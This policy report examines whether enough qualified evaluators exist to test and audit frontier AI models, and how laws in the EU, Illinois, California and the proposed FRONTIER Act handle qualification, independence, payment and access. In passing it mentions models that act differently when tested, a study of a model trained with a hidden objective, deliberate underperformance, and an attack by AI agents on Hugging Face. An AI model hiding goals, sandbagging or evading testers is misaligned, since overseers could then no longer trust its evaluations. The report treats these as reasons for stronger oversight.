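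Consulting firms have more people to reassign. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test Anthropic's safeguards. Accenture is a consultancy, although CNBC groups it with accounting and auditing firms, so the contract does not show that accountants have entered the field. There is better evidence that certification companies have. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, although that standard does not involve testing models.

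Universities provide individual experts more readily than permanent teams. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Most of those companies can't have been developers of the most advanced models, since the AI Office found only about 10 companies to send its safety questions to.

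Adding up these lists counts some organisations twice. SecureBio, for example, works for the AI Office on biological and other weapons risks in a consortium with SaferAI, GovAI and others, has had a contract from CAISI, and tests models for OpenAI (SecureBio, 2026). If laws in Europe and America required more biological evaluations at the same time, both sets of developers could turn to the same laboratory.

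### What the AI Office's headcounts show

Attendance figures are available for two AI Office workshops that brought evaluators together. More than 70 organisations attended the one in December 2024, according to the European Commission's Danish-language notice *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*. For a workshop on 15 July 2026 about the requirements for external evaluators, the office selected 20 organisations, of which 19 took part, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

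The meetings had different purposes, so the fall from 70 to 20 doesn't mean that the field shrank. The European AI Office's *Call for evaluators* (2024) invited registered organisations and university research groups experienced in evaluating general-purpose models. Its topics included discrimination, privacy and disinformation, so a group that measured bias in job advertisements could count the same as one that tested hacking.

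The later figure of 20 is narrower, but it is not a count of qualified testers either. Under the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), applicants could qualify through experience in evaluation "and/or" a record of influential writing on AI governance, so a think tank that had never tested a model could have been eligible. The figure may also omit good laboratories, which had only nine days to respond and might have missed the deadline or seen no benefit in attending an online meeting.

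Neither count measures capacity. A two-person consultancy and an institute with 40 researchers each count as one organisation, even if the institute has no free time until next summer. An agency that wanted a more useful number could ask each organisation:

- how many of its staff have tested a leading model in the past year, and for which risks;
- how many months of work those people could take on next year;
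- which developers it could not assess because of its funding or business ties.

California could soon collect such answers through a state registry of AI auditors. AB 1405, which the governor signed in September, creates the registry, according to CIO Dive. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, which could show how many of the organisations in its network would pass.

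### How many people the regulator has

A regulator with enough testers of its own would depend less on this market. Published figures for the AI Office vary because they cover different groups at different times. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37, close to the 38 that Soares reported. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 of the office's 140-plus staff.

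Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a higher figure of 71, which combines this unit with the one for regulation and compliance. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people as though they were already joining the office, but these are probably the posts proposed for 2027, which are still unfilled.

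Not everyone in the safety unit runs tests, because the unit also has to read providers' reports, send requests for information and advise on the Code. If half of its roughly 40 people tested models full time, they could form three or four teams of five or six. The office has some practical experience. In 2025, it and two other members of an international network of government institutes ran the network's tests of AI agents' hacking abilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

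The EU AI Office has been slow to fill senior posts. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, tportal reports. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had attracted strong researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI but had not yet filled the post of lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

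The office buys much of the expertise it lacks. It put out a tender worth €9 million in six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The research organisation FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced. Capgemini leads the work on hacking with the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. METR also has a contract to advise on loss of control. An even split of the money would give each lot €1.5 million, roughly the price of one laboratory trial with novices.

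Outside estimates of the staff a regulator needs are much higher. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance, and concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They call their estimate a rough first approximation, and they did not measure how well the nine regimes work.

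### Estimating the demand for model testing

A simple formula gives the work that a testing requirement would create:

team-months per year = developers × releases a year × risk areas × team-months per evaluation

If eight developers each had four new models a year, and each model were tested for the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, they would need 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 evaluations a year. Suppose each evaluation took one team a month and a half, with about a month for the 20 business days of testing that the Code gives as an example and half a month to prepare and write up the results. The total would be 128 × 1.5 = 192 team-months (one team working for one month), enough to keep 16 teams busy all year.

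The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Team-months | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 × 4 × 4 × 1.5 | 192 | 16 |
| Five developers, two major releases each | 5 × 2 × 4 × 1.5 | 60 | 5 |
| Half the releases need no outside test because a similar model has passed | 8 × 2 × 4 × 1.5 | 96 | 8 |
| Twelve developers, six releases each | 12 × 6 × 4 × 1.5 | 432 | 36 |
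| Each evaluation takes 11 weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did | 8 × 4 × 4 × 2.5 | 320 | 27 |
| Each evaluation takes four working days | 8 × 4 × 4 × 0.2 | 26 | 2 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small errors compound. If the true value of each of the four inputs is 25% higher than estimated, the total is about 469 team-months, nearly two and a half times the starting case.

The last row of the table is close to what some testers get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its plans and then received only four days, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that at least 20 are often necessary. At four days per evaluation, two teams could process every release in the example, and a legislator might conclude that there is no shortage. A law that required six weeks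 would create seven and a half times as much work from the same number of evaluations.

Tests can be short for reasons other than a shortage of testers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the rush on the companies, which he says have "all the bargaining power". Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to a model, with strict limits on use. Under those conditions, extra staff would spend much of their time waiting.

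Sixteen teams may also be too few even if the estimate is right, because it covers only average demand. The starting case needs four teams for each risk, and a team of virologists can't step in when the hacking specialists are overbooked. Releases may also come at the same time. If each evaluation takes six weeks, 16 teams can handle four releases at once, but if all eight developers release a model in the same six weeks, the evaluations will require 32. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice, too little time to hire anyone for a busy period.

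If each team has six members, like METR's group at Anthropic, 16 teams need 96 people, about twice METR's full-time staff. Chiodo would want larger teams, arguing that an audit team must match the development team role for role because auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand. That standard makes sense for judging a whole company but seems excessive for testing one model for one risk. Automation could reduce the hours of work needed, as Brundage and colleagues expect for some auditing costs, while more complex AI systems could increase them.

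Some of this demand would exist without a mandate. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Some of the resulting assessments might also satisfy a later law, so a legislature should subtract those when it estimates how much demand the law would add.

### A separate count for compliance audits

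The number of compliance audits depends on how many developers a law covers, and hardly at all on how many models they release. The yearly workload in team-months is therefore developers × audits per developer × team-months per audit. If eight developers each need one audit a year and each audit takes a team three months, the total is 24 team-months, or two teams working all year. If each audit took six months, four teams would be needed.

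Such small numbers make a general shortage of auditors unlikely, but a developer could still struggle to find one that it is allowed to hire. The Illinois act bars an auditor that shares a financial interest with the developer. This could matter for firms like Accenture, which, besides its evaluation work, has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, according to NPR. If several large firms had similar deals with the main developers, a particular developer could have very few auditors to choose from, even if hundreds were trained.

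### The dispute in Illinois

Illinois legislators debated the supply of auditors before they passed their audit requirement. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet businesses, told a House committee on 26 May that the bill required "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". It pointed out that no body licensed or certified people to audit the safety of frontier models, yet the state could penalise developers for failing to obtain an audit. It asked legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to commission a study, before the requirement took effect, of whether qualified auditors existed.

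In a related objection, Ninia Linero, a representative of the technology executives' group TechNet, said the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that he had discussed the question with the House's legal staff and that a working group of legislators had researched it. He described a developing ecosystem of "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms that could do the audits. In CBS News' account, he named no firms and gave no numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to hire the auditors, supported the bill throughout.

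NetChoice was right that there was no licensed profession and no agreed standard for auditing frontier safety, but that doesn't mean nobody could do the work. The bill, as NetChoice quoted it, called for "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore lead an audit and hire specialists to interpret the test records. Accountants already have general standards for checking claims that aren't about money, such as the international standard ISAE 3000. These standards cover evidence, independence and reporting, while the criteria come from the developer's framework and the statute.

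NetChoice also complained that no auditor could apply terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". That would be a serious problem for someone judging whether a framework is adequate, but it matters less for the audit Illinois enacted, because the auditor mostly checks the framework, the published reports and the truth of the developer's statements. TechNet's point about subjective judgement is stronger where the auditor must assess internal controls.

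James and Chase Malackowski took a position between the two sides after the bill became law. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, they praise the requirement but write that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They think accounting firms know how to audit a company against written controls but still have to add AI expertise to their methods. Testing laboratories have that expertise but don't usually certify compliance. The Malackowskis co-founded AIQA Global, which sells AI governance and assurance services, so they would benefit if Illinois built such a profession.

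They overstate the case against the testing laboratories. They write that many of these laboratories have research relationships with developers and that the statute forbids such relationships, but by their own summary it bars a shared financial interest. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but uses their models without paying for the computation. Illinois may have to decide whether this free use counts as a financial interest.

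### The historical comparisons

The Malackowskis argue that American institutions have built professions like this before. In 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted their products were safe, an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had introduced grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 brought in independent auditors to check companies' accounts.

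*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds a German example. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection companies.

These examples show that a new technology can lead to a new kind of inspector, but in most of them a legal mandate did not come first. Insurers supported UL because they paid for fire damage, and the German entrepreneurs organised their own inspections. The securities laws are the closest match to Illinois because they required companies to hire outside professionals. But Congress could rely on accountants already in practice, and New York had licensed certified public accountants since 1896. The laws greatly expanded this existing profession and changed its duties.

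According to the Malackowskis, "the sequence never varies": people find a way to measure a technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement. If so, Illinois is in a reasonable position on compliance, which auditors can already check. The outlook is less encouraging for model testing, because AI evaluators have to revise their tests as models improve, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An engineer at UL, by contrast, could overload a cable until it burned and expect much the same result from an identical cable the next year.

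### Whether supply is sufficient for each kind of assessment

For *testing models*, there are enough evaluators for careful work on a limited number of releases. The case with five developers and two major releases each needs five full-time teams, which looks feasible for the existing non-profits, companies and public institutes together. The starting case needs 16 teams, which is more doubtful. METR's trouble with hiring suggests that experienced people are hard to add, even if a few dozen organisations might nominally have that many teams. The shortage also differs by risk. METR and Apollo Research already work on loss of control, and several groups test for hacking or biological risks, but testing for manipulation needs both better methods and more testers.

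Stein and colleagues recommend that public institutes take a direct role in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave more of the testing without such access to private firms under public oversight. In the regimes they studied, public bodies did more of the work themselves when mistakes could seriously harm outsiders and the evidence was sensitive, as in aviation. The AI Office's present staff could run such internal tests on only a few models at a time.

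There are probably enough people to carry out *compliance audits*. Two to four full-time teams are a small demand on the accounting and certification industry, even if each team needs AI specialists. But its firms lack experience with this particular audit. A trial audit of one developer would show whether accountants and AI specialists can work together, and would cost much less than building up a new profession first. The main risk is that the firms with the most experience of AI companies also have business ties to them.

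A headcount is less informative for *judging adequacy*. If four developers fell into the top tier of the FRONTIER Act bill and each of the required half-yearly assessments took three months, the total would again be only 24 team-months a year, or two full-time teams. But those teams would need people who can both run dangerous-capability tests and judge how much risk is acceptable, and without agreed criteria nobody can say who is qualified to make that judgement. Many of the obvious candidates now test models at organisations such as METR or AISI, so each one who joined an IVO would leave a vacancy there.

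## Setting rules for evaluators' qualifications, independence and access

There is not yet a profession or official exam for people who assess developers of frontier models. A law therefore has to settle who decides whether an assessor is qualified, which ties to developers are unacceptable, who pays for the assessment, what the assessor may see and what happens if the work is poor. The table compares the EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois act, two Californian laws signed in September 2026 and the FRONTIER Act bill as introduced.

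| Question | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act bill, for IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an assessor is qualified? | The provider, though the AI Office can disagree | The developer, though the attorney general can disagree | A state agency designates IVOs, but nobody has to hire one | A federal official, before the assessor starts work |
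| Which ties are unacceptable? | The AI Office is developing criteria | A financial interest of either party in the other | Interests likely to impair independence | Ties to the AI industry, as regulations would define them |
| What can an assessor lose after bad work? | The AI Office's confidence | Future clients | Registration or designation | Its licence |

The FRONTIER Act bill also has a lighter scheme for the yearly compliance audit of large developers. These auditors would not need a licence, and the rules on their competence and financial ties closely follow those of Illinois.

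### Deciding who is qualified

Under the Code, external evaluators are adequately qualified if they know the risk in question well, have skill and experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the provider's secrets. These conditions do not specify how much experience is enough or what makes an evaluator independent.

The AI Office wants to use a scoring system to assess evaluators' qualifications and independence, and it presented the system at its workshop in July 2026. According to the European Commission's account of 21 October, a well-qualified evaluator has expertise in the relevant risk and the skills to test models, and an independent evaluator is free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management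 independence. The office replied at the workshop and in a written report, which it describes as its current view.

A good score would help the AI Office judge whether a provider's outside tests are credible, but it would not be a licence. According to the European Commission's call for participants, the workshop also did not cover the experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate models on its behalf.

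With any such system, the office has to decide whether skill can make up for weak independence. Suppose it scored both out of ten and added the results. A laboratory with 9 for skill and 3 for independence would tie with one that got 6 for each, even though the first might depend on the provider for most of its income. Requiring at least 5 for each would exclude the first laboratory, but if that laboratory had the only experienced virologists, the provider would have to use less skilled testers or none.

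Illinois has no scoring system or list of approved auditors. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", as Latham & Watkins report, and the developer decides whether an auditor meets this requirement when hiring one. If the developer misjudges this, the state may find out only after the audit is finished.

California considered a much more powerful body. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member commission that would write standards for legal compliance and higher standards for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field.

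Legislators dropped the commission. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Developers therefore have only a modest legal reason to pay for an audit.

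The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter in that it requires auditors to register for certain audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. In SB 813, this term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If it means the same in AB 1405, a laboratory that only tests whether a model can help make a pathogen may not have to register.

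A registry helps clients find auditors and gives the public somewhere to report misconduct, but registration is weak evidence of skill. A registry can also be expensive. The state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees had to cover $5 million a year, each auditor would pay $250,000 if 20 registered, or $50,000 if 100 did. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fee, but a university group probably couldn't.

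Business groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted auditors to be professionally certified and subject to sanctions for misconduct, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That would protect developers from incompetent auditors with access to their secrets. But a certifying body needs agreed methods to test auditors on, and there are few for evaluating dangerous capabilities. The think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators and actively oversee them, partly so that providers feel confident sharing sensitive information.

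### Matching skills to the task

The Illinois requirement would be too loose for testing models. An accounting firm can meet it by hiring AI specialists, so a firm could qualify with one AI contractor and nobody who understands viruses. The Code avoids this problem by requiring expertise in the particular risk.

The FRONTIER Act bill would require an applicant to list the technical qualifications of the staff and subcontractors it plans to use. An IVO could hire a specialist laboratory for part of an assessment but would remain responsible for the whole. A firm that is good at auditing could therefore work with a small biology group. A drafter could add that each licence covers only named risks and tasks, so that a good record in testing for the risk of hacking would not qualify an organisation to assess the risk of biological weapons.

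Degrees and years of experience are also weaker evidence of skill than a practical exam. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did. A licensing office could set a similar exercise, using a model that hides a harmless ability, and compare what applicants found. The office would need to build new models regularly, since applicants would soon learn the answers to the old ones.

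### The FRONTIER licence, step by step

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The process would then be:

1. An applicant submits a plan listing its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend corrections and check that developers make them, and who will do the work.
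2. The Under Secretary decides whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry and whether every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks can advise on the decision.
3. A very large developer chooses one of the licensed IVOs and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
4. The IVO sends its assessments to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Its lead assessor certifies that the report is accurate and that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest.
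5. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment, for example to reproduce the IVO's findings.
6. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence in certain cases, including when technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete or when models it verified do not reach the required level of risk mitigation.

As an exception to the rule on verified models, an IVO keeps its licence if it found the problem, recommended an adequate correction and can show that the failure happened because the developer ignored the recommendation. This is fair to a careful assessor, but it also gives every IVO a reason to recommend more than it thinks necessary, to protect itself from later blame.

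### Whether the licence solves the problem of outdated tests

The invented Biosecurity Protocol Test (BPT) stops distinguishing between leading models in month nine. An IVO's approved plan could name the BPT but also include an updating rule that requires the IVO to replace the test or add a trial with novices once the best three models all score above 80%. The IVO could then act around month nine without waiting for a legislature or an agency, which makes the licence an improvement on this point over a benchmark named in a statute.

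The improvement depends on whether the licensing office treats its approval of the plan as covering the rule for updating tests or only the list of tests. The bill requires revocation if an IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, but does not say whether a new benchmark needs approval. If approval covered only the list, a cautious IVO might keep using the BPT until it received permission to change. If it also covered the updating rule, the IVO could follow that rule and notify the office.

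The office would also have trouble with an IVO that did not update its tests. Officials would need evidence about newer models and better tests to find that the IVO's methods were obsolete, and gathering it takes much of the expertise the legislature lacked when it avoided naming a benchmark. They might hesitate to revoke one of only two licences, because the developers that used that IVO would have to turn to the other. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action, and a drafter could require a warning and a short deadline before revocation.

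Fathom argues that a competitive market of verifiers can keep pace with the science and that fixed rules cannot. Competition could produce better tests if developers wanted the most demanding IVO. But a developer could also seek an easier assessment by choosing the IVO whose benchmarks its models pass. The result would depend on how closely the office compared IVOs' work.

The licence therefore solves only the routine part of the problem. To make IVOs easier to compare, the office could require each to run the same small set of tests alongside its own. Passing these tests, like passing a benchmark named in a law, should not count as proof of safety.

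Applicants under California's SB 813 also propose their own benchmarks. Designated IVOs must summarise their methods in a yearly report, and the agency must review its own criteria regularly. However, the act does not list obsolete methods among the matters the agency must consider when suspending an IVO. To remove an IVO for relying on the BPT, the agency might have to argue that the IVO was no longer competent.

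### Ties between evaluators and developers

A ban on financial interests is a simple rule, but many ties are hard to classify under it. This table applies the Illinois act and the published summary of AB 1405 to some examples. Several answers are uncertain because no court has interpreted either law.

| Tie | Illinois | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor owns shares in the developer | Barred | Almost certainly barred |
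| Another part of the auditor's firm sells the developer's products | Unclear | Barred if likely to impair independence |
| The developer gives the auditor free computing | Unclear | Depends on the amount and terms |
| An auditor negotiates for a job at the developer during the audit | Not expressly barred, but the report must disclose conflicts | Barred |
| An auditor's partner works at the developer | Not expressly barred, but the report must disclose conflicts | Barred if likely to impair independence |
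| The auditor owns shares in a rival | Not expressly barred, but the report may have to disclose it | Barred if likely to impair independence |

An earlier version of AB 1405 also required auditors to wait 12 months after working for a company before auditing it, and 12 months after auditing a company before working for it. The summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit. A longer waiting period would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with a job, but would also reduce the number of experienced people available in a small field.

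The FRONTIER Act bill goes further and requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry as a whole. This would cover an IVO's shares in a rival of the developer it assesses. But taken literally, it could exclude every IVO, because their clients would be very large developers. The regulations would have to distinguish a normal fee for an assessment from income or benefits that an IVO could lose by criticising a developer.

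METR's disclosures show how hard it is for an evaluator to remove all ties to AI companies. According to NPR, METR says its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and some of the people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with people at the companies during their careers.

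For personal ties, it therefore makes more sense to exclude the individual from an assessment than to exclude the whole organisation. Financial ties need a broader rule, because managers can put pressure on staff who own no shares themselves.

Free computing is a special case because testers need it to do their work. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. If an evaluator has to ask for such help, the developer can refuse, or offer less next time to an evaluator who criticized it. A law could require developers to supply the computing that an approved test needs, and require evaluators to publish how much they receive.

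### When the developer chooses and pays

All four schemes let the developer choose its assessor, and the developer normally pays. Illinois bars payment that depends on the audit's results, and SB 813 does the same for IVOs. The FRONTIER Act bill has the same rule for compliance auditors but not for IVOs, although IVOs would make the more subjective judgements. The bill's conflict-of-interest regulations could fill this gap.

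Such a rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but the assessor may still fear losing next year's contract. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many assessors are small and can come to rely on regular work from one company. Some also hold shares from earlier jobs at AI companies and may be unable to sell them for years.

Credit ratings provide unusually direct evidence on this problem. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied a change in 1974, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's began charging the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors who used the ratings. Its competitor Moody's was already charging issuers. Before the change, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with a greater conflict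 of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

The evidence from financial auditing is less one-sided. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed American companies and found no evidence that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail. They suggest that auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. AI evaluators may have less to fear, because outsiders can rarely check their work and the FRONTIER Act bill would protect IVOs from most lawsuits.

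In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

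This is the strongest evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own assessors, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than an AI model's ability to deceive its testers. A regulator could still repeat a sample of AI evaluations with the same model, settings and token limit. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow this through its power to order extra assessments, but only for the few developers in the top tier.

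Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a pool, developers would pay a levy and an agency would use the money to hire assessors. If eight developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, the pool would need $8 million a year plus administrative costs. The levy could depend on revenue rather than the number of tests, so that a developer would not save money by being tested less.

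Developers would object to letting in an assessor they had not chosen, especially one that also worked for a competitor. The law could let them reject a candidate for a documented conflict or a security problem. A pool would also give the agency influence over evaluators, who might avoid criticising it. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar scheme, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law only required a study, and regulators never adopted the scheme.

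A more modest option keeps the developer as the client but reduces the conflict of interest. American law has done this for financial auditors since 2002. A listed company's independent directors hire the auditor, the audit firm may not sell the company many other kinds of service, and its lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years. A public board inspects the audit firms. For AI, the most useful rule would be the one against selling other services, because large consultancies already do business with developers. Requiring developers to change evaluators often would be harder to manage while so few organisations can test for some risks.

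### Access, and what it lets an evaluator establish

An independent expert can still reach a weak conclusion if the developer allows little access. Under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act bill, assessors get what they reasonably need, but they and the developer can disagree about what that includes. The Code calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (ALs) to make that term more precise.

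| Level | Main access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions that do not refuse, and basic information about training and safeguards | That the model can do the tasks it completed, and that safeguards have obvious weaknesses | Whether a failure shows a lack of ability or a poor test; whether rare inputs trigger hidden behaviour |
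| AL2, grey-box | Also the ability to train the model further, see the probabilities of its outputs and learn how the developer ran its own tests | Better estimates of the model's limits, and whether further training brings out a hidden ability | What causes the behaviour inside the model; whether another method would reveal more |
| AL3, white-box | Also full access to the model's internal calculations, the developer's full test reports and details of the training data | Whether internal signals suggest deliberate underperformance, and whether the developer reported its results accurately | Whether the methods for reading those signals missed something; how the model will behave in new situations |

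An evaluator's level of access matters most when a test finds nothing. If an evaluator with AL1 access sees a model break into a test computer, that is good evidence that the model can do it. If the model fails, deeper access helps to show why. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to biology without a microscope and says that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is a fair warning about tests that find nothing, but it is too harsh on tests that require the model to complete a real task.

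For example, suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts, and needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If the answer is a single word, an evaluator with AL2 access can see the model's probability for that word directly. This works less well for long answers, which the model could phrase in many ways.

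The exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also supports giving evaluators deeper access. The three teams that found the hidden objective could examine the model's internals and training data, whereas the team that failed could only send the model prompts. Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, and access to the training data may have helped as much as access to the model's internals.

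In the Code's terms, Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 to be current best practice, AL2 the state of the art and AL3 more innovative. Even AL1 is more demanding than much current testing, because it includes at least 20 business days of access. They note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also acknowledge that they relied on public information and that people can interpret the Code differently. The AI Office has not adopted these levels.

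Developers have good reasons to be cautious about deeper access. An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities can work out some details of its design, and a leaked report on safeguards could help attackers. A model without refusals could also be misused. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's computers, limiting each tester's access to what the task requires and recording everything the tester does. They consider AL2 clearly feasible and cite the access that OpenAI and Anthropic have given to government institutes. That precedent is a less convincing argument for giving access to a small private laboratory, which may not have a government institute's security.

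A drafter could therefore set AL1 as the minimum for any required model test. The regulator could then demand AL2 when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or when finding no problems would justify weaker safeguards. AL3 seems better suited to pilot projects for now. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used white-box methods on a closed commercial model. The European Commission has since sought experts' views on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company.

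The developer's security rules can also limit access. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a developer could make compliance auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer's rules for IVOs would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on its work. Compliance auditors need a similar duty, since a reader can't tell from a clean report whether the auditor was refused records.

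Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Anthropic's proposal would protect confidential information but otherwise let evaluators publish their concerns, including any about how the developer behaved during the review. Without such a rule, a developer could give generous access and then use its contract with the evaluator to suppress the findings.

### After bad work

Illinois has no auditor's licence that it could withdraw from a careless auditor. Under AB 1405, California's agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency passes its findings to the state accountancy board, which investigates. AB 1405 also bars registered auditors from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing, since junior staff may be the first to know that a team skipped a test. SB 813 sets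 out grounds for ending an IVO's designation, including conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

Revocation under the FRONTIER Act bill is a stronger threat, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal most bad assessors. If a careless IVO approves a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is only about a 1% chance that a catastrophe will expose the mistake within ten years. The licensing office would therefore have to find bad work by repeating tests and reading reports.

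The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and the victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

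Without some limit on liability, few organisations would apply for a licence, because a non-profit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and insurers might refuse to cover it. But complete immunity for negligence frees IVOs from one of the pressures that may keep financial auditors honest. A legislature could instead make an IVO liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of its fee. If the fee were $2 million and the limit five times that, the IVO would risk $10 million, which an insurer could price more easily. Insurers would also have a reason to examine an IVO's methods before covering it.

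## Timing a mandate when standards and evaluators are not ready

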